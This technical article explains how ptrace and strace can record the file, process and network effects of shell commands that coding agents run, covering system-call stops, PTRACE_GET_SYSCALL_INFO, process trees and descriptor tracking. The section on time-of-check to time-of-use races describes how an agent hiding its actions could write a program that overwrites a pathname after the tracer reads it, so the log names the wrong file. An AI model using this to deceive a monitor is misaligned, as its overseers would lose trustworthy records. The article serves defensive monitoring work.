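# Tracing agent-run shell commands with ptrace and strace: how it works and what it costs

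## What strace records that a command's text does not

strace is a diagnostic program for Linux. It runs another program and records each request that the program makes of the operating system, such as opening a file or starting a process. To do this it relies on ptrace, a Linux interface through which one process can stop another, inspect it and let it continue. Programmers mostly use strace to find out why a program hangs or which files it depends on. It also suits a newer job, which is recording what a coding agent's commands did. A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads a codebase, edits it and runs shell commands, often with nobody watching. Afterwards a reviewer usually has the text of those commands, and most of their effects are missing from it.

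Here is a command that an agent might run after a user asks it to move a server to another port:

```
sed -i s/8080/9090/ config.toml && make test
```

The first half runs sed, a stream editor, which replaces 8080 with 9090 in the configuration file config.toml. If sed succeeds, the shell runs the second half, where the build tool make looks up the target `test` in the project's Makefile and runs its commands. The line contains the names of one file and two programs, but an actual run involves many more of both.

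When run with `-i` ("in place"), GNU sed, the usual version on Linux, writes its output to a temporary file and then renames that file to the original's name, according to GNU's *Command-Line Options*. It does not write into the original file. In *econf*, a thread on a Gentoo Linux mailing list, Warner (2013) confirmed this with strace. On a file called foo, sed opened foo for reading, created `./sedfDxBxl` and renamed it to foo.

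The rename has side effects. *“In-place” editing of files* (2011) points out that the file has a different inode number afterwards (the number by which a file system identifies a file), so any other hard link to the old config.toml still leads to the file with the old port. If config.toml is a symbolic link, GNU sed by default breaks the link and leaves its target unmodified. It also replaces the file even if the file doesn't contain 8080. In older versions, a failed command such as `sed -i s//b/ F` could leave its temporary file in the same directory as F, a bug that Meyering fixed in the patch *sed -i* (2015).

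`make test` is even more opaque, because what it runs depends on the Makefile. In a C project it may start gcc, which runs a compiler, an assembler and a linker as separate programs and passes temporary files between them. In a Python project it may start pytest, which by default writes cache directories into the source tree. The tests themselves may create databases, write logs or open network connections. A short command can also make tens of thousands of system calls. Khan and Sharma, in *Discovering Linux kernel subsystems used by a workload*, a guide in the kernel's documentation, ran strace on the benchmark command `perf bench all` and counted 48,560 calls to open files and 1,077 calls to create processes or threads.

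Khan and Sharma also caution that such a trace covers only the calls a workload made during that run. Once everything is compiled, a second `make test` may start far fewer programs than the first.

### System calls, processes and tracers

A system call is a request from a program to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the disks, the network and the creation of processes. The Linux manual page *syscalls(2)* describes it as the fundamental interface between an application and the kernel. Most programs make system calls through small wrapper functions in the C library. With some exceptions, a program cannot change a file or start another program without a system call, so the boundary between program and kernel is a good place to record a program's effects.

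A process is a running program together with its memory and open files. It contains one or more threads, which execute instructions independently. In the example, sed, make and the shell that interprets `&&` are separate processes, and make then starts more.

When a process opens a file, the kernel returns a file descriptor, a number the process then uses to refer to that file. *open(2)* defines it as a small nonnegative integer that indexes the process's table of open files. Sockets, the endpoints of network connections, have descriptors too. Descriptors 0, 1 and 2 are conventionally standard input, standard output and standard error, so the first file a program opens usually gets number 3.

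In ptrace's terminology, the observing process is the tracer and the observed thread is the tracee. According to *ptrace(2)*, a tracee is always a single thread, so a process with eight threads can have eight tracees. When strace runs the example, strace is the tracer. It stops each tracee twice per system call, once before the call runs and once after it returns, and reads the arguments and the result. At each stop, the processor switches from the tracee to strace and back. Each switch from one process or thread to another is called a context switch, and these switches are a large part of why traced commands run more slowly.

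By default, strace traces only the process it started, and the `-f` option makes it follow child processes too. Khan and Sharma ran it without `-f` on paxtest, a security test that runs a set of small programs. Their table lists 38 calls that create a process but only one `execve`, the call that loads a program. The other programs presumably started in child processes that strace was not following. A trace of `make test` without `-f` would likewise miss the programs that `make` starts.

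According to the history in *strace(1)*, the program's manual page, Paul Kranenburg wrote the original strace for SunOS, a Unix system from Sun Microsystems, and Branko Lankester ported a 1991 release to Linux and wrote the kernel support for it. Dmitry Levin has maintained it since 2009. In April, Levin (2026) explained in *strace 7.0 released* that new versions come out alongside new Linux kernels. By the end of October, Debian's *strace* page listed version 7.3.

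### How to read a line of strace output

Each line of a trace holds the name of a system call, its arguments in parentheses, an equals sign and the return value. The manual page gives one call that succeeded and one that failed:

```
open("/dev/null", O_RDONLY) = 3

open("/foo/bar", O_RDONLY) = -1 ENOENT (No such file or directory)
```

In the first example, a program asked to open `/dev/null` for reading only, and the kernel returned file descriptor 3. In the second, -1 means the call failed, `ENOENT` is the error's symbolic name, and the text in parentheses describes the error. On most machines, the kernel returns a negative error number. The C library's wrapper function makes this number positive, stores it in a variable called `errno` and returns -1 to the program. strace prints the result in the form C programmers would recognise.

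Applied to the example, the pattern that Warner found would look roughly like this on a current system, with a random suffix in the temporary file's name:

```
openat(AT_FDCWD, "config.toml", O_RDONLY) = 3
openat(AT_FDCWD, "./sedQ7mZkP", O_RDWR|O_CREAT|O_EXCL, 0600) = 4
rename("./sedQ7mZkP", "config.toml") = 0
```

`openat` is a newer version of `open`, and `AT_FDCWD` means that the path starts from the current directory. `O_CREAT` creates the file if it does not exist, so a successful call with that flag alone doesn't show whether the file is new. Adding `O_EXCL` makes the call fail if the file already exists. The call in the second line used both flags and succeeded, returning 4, so sed must have created the file. The return value of 0 in the last line means that the rename worked, and the new configuration took effect at that moment.

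A program that builds an effect log (a record of the files a command changed, the programs it started and the connections it opened) cannot detect every in-place edit by looking only for a `rename`. Perl's `-i` option looks just like sed's, but *“In-place” editing of files* reported in 2011 that Perl removed the original file's name and then created a new file under it. That sequence has an `unlink` and no `rename`, though the user sees the same result.

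Calls that read or write contain a descriptor where a reader might expect a file name. The same article has a good example, in which the text tool awk adds a line to the top of a file that the shell has already opened as awk's standard output. The trace includes a `write` of 95 bytes to descriptor 1, and no call by awk that opened it. To learn which file changed, one has to know what the shell did earlier. (strace has been able to print the path beside the number since 2012.)

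The trace can also show events in a different order from the program's text. The awk program prints its new line before it reads any input, but the trace shows a `read` of 70 bytes first and the `write` afterwards. awk held its output in a buffer in its own memory and passed it to the kernel in one piece at the end. strace records only that last step, because adding text to the buffer doesn't require a system call.

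A command like `make test` may run several processes at once, so strace identifies each one with a prefix such as `[pid 28772]`. If one process makes a call while another's is still in progress, strace marks the earlier call as `<unfinished ...>` and prints a second line containing the word `resumed` when it returns. Signals, the short notifications that the kernel delivers to processes, appear on separate lines that begin with three hyphens. strace cuts strings off after 32 bytes unless the user sets a higher limit, so a trace may show that a program wrote 4,000 bytes but omit the part that changed.

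### Why return values matter

Suppose that the test suite begins by deleting a database left over from an earlier run, and that there was no earlier run. The trace would contain this line:

```
unlink("test.db") = -1 ENOENT (No such file or directory)
```

`unlink` removes a name from a directory and is the usual way to delete a file. Here it returned -1, which means the named file has not changed, according to the POSIX standard (*unlink(3p)*). An effect log based only on call names would wrongly report a deletion.

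Failed calls are routine. When a program looks for make in each directory of its search path, it may try to run `/usr/local/bin/make`, get `ENOENT`, and then succeed with `/usr/bin/make`, so the trace shows two `execve` lines even though only one program started. strace can leave out failed calls, which is usually right for a list of effects, but a security reviewer may want to keep some of them. An `unlink` that failed with `EACCES` (permission denied) changed nothing on disk, but it shows that something in the command tried to delete a file it had no right to delete.

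A return value of 0 from `unlink` shows only that the name was removed. The file's contents remain on disk if the file has another hard link, or for as long as any process still has it open.

Network calls follow the same rule. If the tests in the example try to reach the server on its new port while the server is not running, the trace will contain a `connect` call to port 9090 that failed with the error `ECONNREFUSED`. The log should then list a failed connection attempt.

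### Tool-call transcripts

Agents already keep a transcript of tool calls and the results returned to the model. A tool call is a request from the language model that the agent carries out, such as reading a file or running a shell command. For the example, the transcript would typically hold a single entry with the command line and whatever sed and make printed. The temporary file, the processes under make and the files that the tests wrote would appear only if some program printed their names.

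The two kinds of record are easy to confuse, partly because of names. A Python package called agent-strace has the slogan "strace for AI agents". Its documentation, on PyPI's *agent-trace* page, describes three main ways of collecting data, none of which uses ptrace. The first is hooks, which make a coding agent such as Claude Code run agent-strace at set points, including before and after a tool call. The second is a proxy that copies messages between an agent and a server offering it tools over MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools). The third is a decorator, a marker that a Python programmer puts on a function to log each call to it. All three work at the level of tool calls and model requests.

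The blog post *Tracing what agents do, not what they say* nevertheless describes the package's traces as showing the "system layer". The post's sample output consists of tool calls: a Read of one source file, a Write of another, and an audit line recording that an agent ran `uv run pytest`. That last line has the same limitation as `make test`. The audit also flags an agent for violating a policy against reading `.env`, a file that often holds passwords. If a test inside the pytest run had opened `.env`, no tool call would have recorded it and the audit would not have flagged it, but a system call trace of the pytest command would contain the `openat`.

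Transcripts do contain information that strace cannot supply, such as the user's prompt, the model's replies and the cost of each step. They also record actions that involve no shell command. When an agent edits a file with its built-in editing tool, the agent's own process usually makes the system calls, so a tracer that watches only the agent's shell commands does not record the edit.

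## How ptrace stops a process and reads its system calls

strace assembles a line such as `openat(AT_FDCWD, "config.toml", O_RDONLY) = 3` from the two stops it makes at each system call. The stop before the call runs is the entry stop, and the one after it returns is the exit stop. In *ptrace(2)* they have the names syscall-enter-stop and syscall-exit-stop.

### One openat call, step by step

Suppose strace is already tracing sed on an x86-64 machine, and sed is at a stop. The call then proceeds like this:

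1. strace resumes sed with the ptrace request `PTRACE_SYSCALL`, which lets it run until it next enters or leaves a system call. strace then calls `waitpid`, with which a process waits for a change in one of its children or tracees, and sleeps.
2. sed puts 257, the number of `openat`, into the register `rax` (a register is a small storage slot in the processor). It puts the arguments into `rdi`, `rsi` and `rdx`, and executes the instruction that enters the kernel.
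3. The kernel halts sed before doing any of the work. This is the entry stop. In strace, `waitpid` returns sed's thread ID and a status word.
4. strace reads the registers. `rsi` contains only the address of the file name, so strace also has to fetch the text `config.toml` from sed's memory.
5. strace issues `PTRACE_SYSCALL` again and goes back to `waitpid`. The kernel opens the file.
6. The kernel halts sed a second time, now with the result, 3, in `rax`. strace reads it, finishes the line and resumes sed as in step 1.

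null program's *Intercepting and Emulating Linux System Calls with Ptrace* points out a trap in step 4. By the time of the entry stop, the kernel has moved the call's number to a separate slot called `orig_rax`, and a tracer that looks for it in `rax` finds something else.

Step 5 can take any amount of time. A `read` from a network connection may wait for minutes, and the tracee counts as running under ptrace throughout. A tracer with several tracees therefore waits for whichever stops next, which is why strace's output can contain `<unfinished ...>` lines.

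Some calls have an entry stop but no exit stop. `exit_group`, which ends a process, never returns. SIGKILL, which a process cannot block or handle, can also end a tracee during a call without an exit stop. If an agent kills a test suite for exceeding its time limit, the last call of each thread may have no recorded result, and an effect log should mark its outcome as unknown. After a signal interrupts a call, the kernel may restart it, so that one `read` in the program's source appears twice in the trace.

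### The tracer's main loop

This pseudocode shows the whole cycle as a short loop. `stop_signal` extracts the signal number from the status word, and the `PTRACE_GET_SYSCALL_INFO` request returns the details of the current system call.

```
start the command at a stop, with TRACESYSGOOD and TRACEEXEC set
PTRACE_SYSCALL(command, 0)
while any tracee is left:
    tid, status = waitpid(any tracee)
    if status reports a death: forget tid; continue
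    signal = 0
    if stop_signal(status) == SIGTRAP | 0x80:
        info = PTRACE_GET_SYSCALL_INFO(tid)
        if info.op == ENTRY:
            pending[tid] = info.nr, info.args, read_paths(tid, info)
        else if info.op == EXIT:
            log(tid, pending[tid], info.rval)
    else if status >> 16 == 0:
        signal = stop_signal(status)      # an ordinary signal: pass it on
    PTRACE_SYSCALL(tid, signal)
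```

A tracee also stops whenever it is about to receive a signal, and the signal reaches it only if the tracer passes it on, which the loop does with the `signal` variable. If the loop always passed 0 instead, pressing Ctrl-C would have no effect on the traced command.

The C version by null program is even simpler. It follows a single tracee, relies on entry and exit stops strictly alternating, and prints every argument as a number, so a pathname appears as an address. A real tracer needs more error handling than either version. SIGKILL can kill a tracee even while it is stopped, so any ptrace request may fail with `ESRCH` ("no such process").

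### Starting a trace

To trace a new command, the tracer usually forks, which creates a child process that is a copy of itself. The child issues the request `PTRACE_TRACEME`, which makes its parent its tracer. This request does not itself stop the child, so the child commonly sends itself SIGSTOP, a signal that pauses a process. The parent waits for that stop, sets its tracing options and resumes the child without delivering the signal. The child then calls `execve` to run the command.

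One of those options should be `PTRACE_O_TRACEEXEC`, which reports each exec as an event stop. If a tracer that started this way omits it, the kernel sends the tracee an extra SIGTRAP after every successful `execve`. SIGTRAP kills a program that doesn't handle it, so a loop that passed on every signal would kill the command as soon as it started.

A tracer can also attach to a running process, such as a shell that an agent keeps open between commands. The older request for this, `PTRACE_ATTACH`, sends the thread a SIGSTOP. The tracer must then identify this SIGSTOP among any other signals that arrive and suppress it. If another process sends a SIGSTOP at the same time, that one may be lost, which *ptrace(2)* describes as a design bug. The extra signal can also disturb the program. In the manual page's example, strace attaches to a program that is waiting in `epoll_wait` for activity on a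 set of descriptors, and the call returns early with the error `EINTR`. That program checks the time and waits again, but one that doesn't expect the error may misbehave.

`PTRACE_SEIZE`, available since Linux 3.4, attaches to a thread without stopping it or sending it a signal. The tracer can then stop the thread with `PTRACE_INTERRUPT`, which also sends no signal.

`PTRACE_SEIZE` also fixes a problem that arises when a user suspends a traced program, which stops all its threads. Under `PTRACE_ATTACH`, a tracer that resumes the threads cancels the suspension, and a tracer that leaves them stopped isn't notified of the later signal to continue. With a seized tracee, the tracer can instead use `PTRACE_LISTEN`, which keeps a thread suspended but still lets the tracer receive new events from it. strace has used `PTRACE_SEIZE` where the kernel supports it since 2013, according to strace's *Noteworthy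 changes in release 4.8* (2013).

Permissions are another reason to start commands under the tracer instead of attaching later. Many Linux systems include Yama, a security module that restricts ptrace. Under its default setting, a process without special privileges can attach only to its own descendants, unless the target has explicitly allowed it. `PTRACE_TRACEME` still works as usual. One stricter setting requires the `CAP_SYS_PTRACE` privilege for both methods, and another forbids both.

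### How the tracer tells stops apart

`waitpid` reports the tracee's status in one integer, the status word. If the lowest byte is `0x7f`, the tracee has stopped rather than ended. The next byte contains a signal number, and the bits above that identify a ptrace event, if there is one. ptrace reports system call stops as SIGTRAP (signal 5), but a program can also receive a genuine SIGTRAP. The option `PTRACE_O_TRACESYSGOOD` distinguishes the two by adding `0x80` to the signal number at system call stops.

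| What happened | Status word |
|---|---|
| Entry or exit stop, with `PTRACE_O_TRACESYSGOOD` | `0x857f` |
| Entry or exit stop, without it | `0x057f` |
| A genuine SIGTRAP is about to reach the program | `0x057f` |
| SIGINT (Ctrl-C) is about to reach the program | `0x027f` |
| Event stop for an exec | `0x4057f` |
| The process exited with code 1 | `0x0100` |

Without `PTRACE_O_TRACESYSGOOD`, a tracer can still distinguish system-call stops from real `SIGTRAP` signals by querying the signal with `PTRACE_GETSIGINFO`, but this requires an extra request at every stop. *ptrace(2)* recommends the option because it avoids this overhead.

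Entry and exit stops still have the same status word, so for most of ptrace's history the tracer had to track which was which. It kept a flag for each tracee and flipped it at every system call stop, treating the stops as alternating entries and exits. If it missed one, it misread all of that tracee's later calls.

Khabirova describes a long-standing strace bug in *ptrace*, the kernel patch that eventually solved the problem. When strace attached to a process in the middle of an `execve`, the first stop was an exit stop, but strace treated it as an entry stop. On x86-64, a simple tracer that is one stop out of step in this way would read each call's "result" at the next call's entry stop, where `rax` contains the code for `ENOSYS` ("function not implemented"). Every call would seem to have failed, so an effect log that leaves out failed calls would be empty.

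A second problem had no reliable workaround, according to *What could be done in the kernel to make strace happy* (Levin, Khabirova and Syromyatnikov, 2018), a talk at a conference of Linux developers. A 64-bit program on x86 can enter the kernel through `int 0x80`, the instruction that 32-bit programs traditionally use. The kernel then looks the call up in its 32-bit table, where the numbers mean different things. Number 10, for instance, is `unlink` in the 32-bit table and `mprotect` in the 64-bit one, so a tracer that assumed the 64-bit table would log a file deletion as a change to memory permissions.

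### PTRACE_GET_SYSCALL_INFO

The three maintainers proposed a new request, `PTRACE_GET_SYSCALL_INFO`, which Linux 5.3 introduced in 2019. The release notes from strace (2018) list support for it in version 4.26, released in December 2018, before the kernel included it. The request fills in a structure that identifies the kind of stop and contains the call's details. For sed's `openat`, the main fields would be as follows.

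| Field | Filled in at | Content for sed's `openat` |
|---|---|---|
| `op` | every system call stop | the kind of stop: entry, exit or seccomp |
| `arch` | every system call stop | the code for x86-64, which selects the table of call numbers |
| `instruction_pointer`, `stack_pointer` | every system call stop | two addresses in sed's memory |
| `entry.nr` | entry stop | 257 |
| `entry.args` | entry stop | six slots: `AT_FDCWD`, the address of `config.toml`, `O_RDONLY`, and three that do not matter here |
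| `exit.rval` | exit stop | 3 |
| `exit.is_error` | exit stop | 0, so `rval` is a result and not an error code |

The `seccomp` part of the structure has the same number and arguments as the entry part, plus a value from the seccomp filter that caused the stop. The entry, exit and seccomp parts share the same memory, so a tracer has to check `op` before it reads any of them. The tracer must also set `PTRACE_O_TRACESYSGOOD` beforehand. Otherwise `op` is `PTRACE_SYSCALL_INFO_NONE` at entry and exit stops, and the details are missing.

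The `op` field shows whether the process has stopped at the entry to a system call or the exit from it, so the tracer doesn't have to count stops. The `arch` field shows which system call convention the process used, even when a 64-bit process makes a 32-bit call through `int 0x80`. Tracers also need much less architecture-specific code with this request. Khabirova notes that on some architectures a tracer needed a separate ptrace request for every argument and for the return value. Later requests copied registers in blocks, but Davoli and Berardi (2025) point out in *Status and Desiderata for Syscall Tracing and Virtualization Support* that the layout of those blocks still differed between architectures.

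Tracers can change calls as well as read them, though a program that only writes an effect log doesn't need to. In null program's example, the tracer blocks a call by replacing its number with an invalid one at the entry stop and writing the error `EPERM` ("operation not permitted") into `rax` at the exit stop. Since Linux 6.16, tracers can use `PTRACE_SET_SYSCALL_INFO` to make such changes the same way on every architecture, which was its purpose according to Levin (2025), in *[PATCH v7 5/6] ptrace*. It can modify only the call's number, arguments and return value. The strace version released alongside that kernel already used it, as strace (2025) announced. A patch by Davoli (2026), in *[PATCH v6 1/2] ptrace* would let a tracer skip a call at a seccomp stop and supply the return value itself.

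### Fetching pathnames from the tracee's memory

The `args` field for `openat` contains the address of the pathname, which is valid only in sed's memory. The oldest way to read the pathname is `PTRACE_PEEKDATA`, which returns one machine word per request, or 8 bytes on a 64-bit system. With its terminating zero byte, `config.toml` takes up 12 bytes, so the tracer needs two requests if the text begins on a word boundary. A 100-character path would need 13. Each request is a system call by the tracer, and the tracee stays stopped while the tracer makes them.

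`process_vm_readv`, added in Linux 3.2, copies a whole block in one call. Vlasenko (2012), in *[PATCH/RFC] strace* changed strace to read 256-byte blocks this way and timed three traced runs of `ls -l /usr/lib` before and after. The average time fell by 28%, from 0.37 to 0.26 seconds. This was a small test of one command, but `ls -l` makes many calls with pathname arguments, much as compilers do.

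The tracer has to read a pathname before its length is known, so the read may extend into the next page of memory (usually 4 KiB), which may not be mapped in the tracee. The Linux man page *process_vm_readv(2)* therefore advises splitting the read in two at the page boundary, so that the first part succeeds even if the second fails.

A process can clear its "dumpable" flag, which programs that handle secrets do to keep other processes from accessing their memory. Khabirova reports that `PTRACE_PEEKDATA` and `process_vm_readv` both become unavailable after that. On x86-64, the tracer can still get the system call's number and raw arguments, so the log would show that the program opened a file but not the file's name.

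### When a pathname changes after the tracer reads it

The kernel does not use the tracer's copy of the pathname. After the tracer resumes the tracee, the kernel makes its own copy from the tracee's memory, and by then the text may be different. Take a program with two threads, A and B:

1. Thread A calls `openat` on a buffer that contains `notes.txt`, and halts at the entry stop.
2. The tracer reads `notes.txt` from the buffer.
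3. Thread B overwrites the buffer with `.env`.
4. The tracer resumes thread A. The kernel copies `.env` from the buffer and opens that file.

The log now contains a successful `openat` of `notes.txt`, which the program never opened. Tracing thread B as well does not help, because writing to memory requires no system call and so causes no stop. A separate process that shares the memory can do the same.

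Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race, and it affects many system calls. In *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026) found that 282 of the 407 system calls in Linux 6.14 take at least one pointer to a program's memory. In 96 of them a pointer leads to a file name or file handle, and in 8 to a socket address. They also note that an attacker can lengthen the time between the two reads, for example with `userfaultfd`, which lets a program handle its own page faults.

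In ordinary builds and tests, this race should almost never change an entry in an effect log. A program that overwrites a pathname while another thread is using it would sometimes open the wrong file even without a tracer, so its developers would have to fix it. But a program can also be written to deceive the tracer, and a coding agent can write and run one in a single command. If the agent is trying to hide what it does, a pathname read at an entry stop is therefore weak evidence of which file the call used.

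Calls that return a descriptor allow a partial remedy. At the exit stop of a successful `openat`, the tracer can look up the new descriptor in `/proc`, where the kernel publishes information about processes, and find the file that the kernel opened. Another thread could still close the descriptor and reuse its number before the tracer looks, though this is harder to arrange. `unlink` and `rename` return no descriptor, so the tracer has only the path text in memory.

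A complete solution has to use the kernel's own copy of the arguments. Woodhouse (2005), in *audit vs. ptrace races*, insisted on this for the kernel's audit system, which keeps security logs. Kirch (2005), in *audit vs. ptrace races*, replied that SUSE's audit code had moved away from trace hooks mainly for this reason, and now collected arguments inside the kernel functions that act on them. Linux's security modules also run after the kernel has copied the arguments, and Houssel and colleagues rate monitoring there as more resistant to the race. ptrace has no equivalent, and newer interfaces that hand a call to an outside process have the same weakness. Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* warns that an attacker may rewrite the arguments while the observer is deciding whether to let the call continue.

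A pathname can mislead a tracer even if its text doesn't change. MIT's *System call interposition* (2025), a set of lecture notes on operating systems, lists symbolic links, the current directory and renamed directories among the things that can change while an observer examines a call. If another process replaces a directory with a symbolic link after the tracer reads the path but before the kernel looks it up, the kernel reaches a different file from the one the tracer expected.

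### PTRACE_SYSCALL and PTRACE_CONT

The tracer ends each stop with a request that resumes the tracee, and the choice of request determines where the tracee stops next. After `PTRACE_SYSCALL`, the tracee stops at the next entry to or exit from a system call. After `PTRACE_CONT`, it doesn't stop at system calls, only for signals and for events the tracer has asked for. Either request can also deliver a signal to the tracee.

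The tracer chooses how to resume the process at each stop. If it uses `PTRACE_CONT` at an entry stop, the call runs and no exit stop follows. This avoids a stop but loses the return value, which an effect log needs.

`PTRACE_SYSCALL` stops the tracee at every system call, so a tracer that only needs to log file changes still has to handle all the other calls. In the benchmark that Khan and Sharma traced, calls to open files alone would cause 97,120 stops, two for each call. Resuming with `PTRACE_CONT` would avoid these stops, but the tracer would then have no calls to log. A seccomp filter can limit the stops to chosen calls. The tracer resumes the tracee with `PTRACE_CONT`, the filter stops it at a chosen call, and the tracer then uses `PTRACE_SYSCALL` once to reach the exit stop and read the return value.

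## Following a command through forks, vforks, threads and execs

Tracing only the shell in the running example would miss nearly every effect of the command, so the tracer has to follow each process that the shell and `make` create.

A simple way to trace a child process is to wait until `fork` returns its process ID and then attach to it. Torvalds (1999), in *Re: vfork*, a message on the Linux kernel mailing list, pointed out two problems with this method. The child may already have made several system calls by the time the tracer attaches, and the method fails completely with `vfork`, because the parent's call returns only after the child has loaded its new program or exited.

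ptrace avoids both problems through options that make the kernel attach the tracer to a child at the moment of creation. The child then stops before it runs any of its own code, so the tracer sees its first system call.

### The events that report new processes and programs

A tracer that follows a whole command needs the first four options in this table. The fifth matters only for vfork.

| Option | What it reports | Status word | Result of `PTRACE_GETEVENTMSG` |
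|---|---|---|---|
| `PTRACE_O_TRACEFORK` | a fork | `0x1057f` | the child's ID |
| `PTRACE_O_TRACEVFORK` | a vfork | `0x2057f` | the child's ID |
| `PTRACE_O_TRACECLONE` | any other clone, usually a new thread | `0x3057f` | the new thread's ID |
| `PTRACE_O_TRACEEXEC` | a successful exec | `0x4057f` | the thread's ID before the exec |
| `PTRACE_O_TRACEVFORKDONE` | the end of the parent's wait after a vfork | `0x5057f` | the child's ID |

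The fork, vfork and clone options each attach the tracer to the child and stop the parent just before its call returns. While the parent is stopped, the tracer uses `PTRACE_GETEVENTMSG` to get the child's ID.

The tracer could also read the ID from the call's return value at the exit stop, but it may not be able to use that number. If the command runs in a container with its own process numbering, the call might return 7 while the tracer has to use 48213. `PTRACE_GETEVENTMSG` returns the ID the tracer needs. strace can print both IDs with `--decode-pids=pidns`.

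`PTRACE_SETOPTIONS` applies to one tracee and replaces all its earlier options. Descendants that the kernel attaches automatically inherit the options, so setting them once on the shell is enough to follow a linker four generations further down. If the tracer attached to the shell with `PTRACE_SEIZE`, these descendants inherit that behaviour too, and each one's first stop is a `PTRACE_EVENT_STOP`. Otherwise the first stop is a SIGSTOP, which the tracer should not deliver to the child.

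The kind of event depends on the flags of the call, not on its name. The usual C library on Linux implements `fork` with the `clone` system call, so a trace shows `clone` where the source code has `fork`. Each `clone` includes an exit signal, which the kernel sends to the parent when the child ends. *ptrace(2)* gives these rules:

1. If the flags include `CLONE_VFORK`, the kernel reports a vfork.
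2. Otherwise, if the exit signal is SIGCHLD, it reports a fork.
3. In all other cases it reports a clone.

Each report requires the matching option, so a tracer should set all three. A process can still pass the `CLONE_UNTRACED` flag to `clone` to create a child that strace does not trace, as *strace(1)* documents.

### Building the process tree of make test

Suppose the Makefile in the example contains this target:

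```
test:
	gcc -o run_tests tests.c
	./run_tests > test.log
```

With invented process IDs, the tracer could build the tree as follows:

1. The tracer starts the shell as process 4100 and sets the options. This is the root of the tree.
2. A fork event arrives from 4100, and `PTRACE_GETEVENTMSG` returns 4101. The tracer records 4101 as a child of 4100 that is still running the shell's program, since a fork copies the parent. An exec event from 4101 then changes its program to sed.
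3. sed exits. The shell forks again, and the new process, 4102, execs make.
4. make creates 4103 for the first line of the target, and 4103 execs gcc. gcc creates three processes in turn, for the compiler `cc1`, the assembler `as` and `collect2`, a program that starts the linker `ld`.
5. make creates 4108 for the second line. The line contains a redirection, `>`, so make runs it through a shell. That shell opens `test.log` and then execs `run_tests` in the same process.

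The finished tree looks like this:

```
4100 sh
├── 4101 sh → sed
└── 4102 sh → make
    ├── 4103 make → gcc
    │   ├── 4104 gcc → cc1
    │   ├── 4105 gcc → as
    │   └── 4106 gcc → collect2
    │       └── 4107 collect2 → ld
    └── 4108 make → sh → run_tests
```

The arrows represent execs. The shape varies between shells because some exec the last command of a line without forking first, while others fork every time. In this run, the outer shell forked for `make`, and the inner one did not fork for `run_tests`.

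The tracer has to copy the program's path at the entry stop of `execve`, because a successful exec discards the old memory, including the path. It should add the program to the tree only when the exec event arrives. A failed `execve` causes no such event, so a search through several directories for gcc adds only one program. The tracer can instead look up `/proc/4103/exe` at the event, but for a script, this link points to the interpreter, such as Python.

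A tree built from events also remains correct after a parent exits. The kernel gives an orphaned process a new parent, so a tool that inspected `/proc` later would find a different tree. The kernel can also reuse the ID of a finished process during a long build, so the tracer should close a process's record when it exits and start a new one if the ID reappears.

The tracer must keep collecting these exits. According to *ptrace(2)*, the kernel reports a process's death to its real parent only after the tracer has received the report through `waitpid`. If the tracer never collected gcc's exit, make would wait for gcc forever.

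### Assigning each file change to a program

Each change belongs to the program that its process was running at the time of the call. For the example, the main entries would be these:

| Change | System call | Process | Program at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces `config.toml` | `rename` | 4101 | sed |
| Writes temporary assembly code | `write` | 4104 | `cc1` |
| Creates `run_tests` | `openat` | 4107 | `ld` |
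| Deletes gcc's temporary files | `unlink` | 4103 | gcc |
| Creates `test.log` | `openat` | 4108 | sh |
| Fills `test.log` | `write` | 4108 | `run_tests` |

The last two rows have the same process ID but different programs. If the tracer stored only one program name per process, it would label both rows `sh` or both `run_tests`, depending on when it looked up the name. It needs to record every program each process runs and the point at which each exec took effect.

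It also needs to know what `run_tests` had open, since the shell opened `test.log` as the program's descriptor 1. To resolve the descriptor, a tracer can keep a table for each process and update it by these rules:

- A fork or vfork gives the child a copy of the parent's table.
- An exec keeps the table, except for descriptors marked close-on-exec (for example, those opened with `O_CLOEXEC`).
- A `clone` with the flag `CLONE_FILES`, which threads normally use, makes both sides share one table. If one thread closes descriptor 5, it closes for all of them.

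The current directory works similarly, with `CLONE_FS` as the flag for sharing it. The tracer needs the directory to resolve a relative path such as `config.toml`. Looking up descriptors and directories in `/proc` at each stop is simpler than tracking them, but it adds work while the tracee waits.

A reviewer often needs more than the name of the immediate program. "`ld` created `run_tests`" is easier to understand when shown with the chain of processes that led to `ld`: the agent's command, make, gcc and `collect2`.

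strace's own labels can be wrong here. Its `-Y` option prints a command name beside each process ID. Salem (2026), in *Why does strace print the wrong command name?*, ran `env cat /proc/self/comm` under strace 6.18. In this command, env execs cat, and cat prints the name that the kernel has stored for its own process. The trace contained `293976<env> write(1, "cat\n", 4)`. The kernel had the right name, cat, but strace still labelled the process env. When Salem ran cat without env, the label was correct. Salem traced the problem to strace's code, which treated the second `execve` as a failure and so did not update the name, although the trace showed a return value of 0. An effect log should therefore take program names from exec events, not from `-Y`.

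### When a child stops before its parent reports it

After a fork, the tracer receives the child's first stop and the parent's fork event, which can arrive in either order. The kernel starts the child before it stops the parent for the event, so on a machine with several processors the child may stop first. The tracer then gets a stop from an ID it has never seen.

*'strace -f' regression, bisected to tracehook* (2008), a kernel bug report, gives an example. strace printed `Process 399 attached (waiting for parent)` in the middle of the parent's `clone` line, before the return value, 399. The reported bug was a separate problem, in which strace could not resume the new child and began to trace it only after it had run for some time.

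A tracer that builds a tree can hold an unknown process at its first stop until the parent's event arrives. The main loop then needs these additions:

```
on a stop from tid:
    if tid is not in tasks:
        early.add(tid)                        # leave it stopped
    else if the event is FORK, VFORK or CLONE:
        child = PTRACE_GETEVENTMSG(tid)
        tasks[child] = new record, with parent = tid
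        if child is in early:
            early.remove(child)
            PTRACE_SYSCALL(child, 0)          # 0 drops the first SIGSTOP
        else:
            tasks[child].first_stop_due = true
        PTRACE_SYSCALL(tid, 0)
```

The `first_stop_due` flag covers the opposite order. It lets the tracer recognise and drop the child's initial SIGSTOP but still pass on any later one.

Holding the child carries a small risk. If something kills the parent after it creates the child but before the event stop, the event never arrives and the child stays stopped. An agent that kills commands at a time limit could cause this. As a fallback, the tracer can read the parent's ID from `/proc/<pid>/status` at the child's first stop, or release the child after a short wait and record its parent as unknown.

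strace doesn't hold the child. The code in CentOS's *strace rh1466535.patch*, from 2017, adopts an unknown process at once if strace is following children, and prints that it has attached. If strace is not following children, the patched code detaches from the process. The earlier code let it continue with strace still attached. Adopting at once works for strace because each line of its output needs only a process ID. An effect log can do the same if it allows for a parent that it fills in later.

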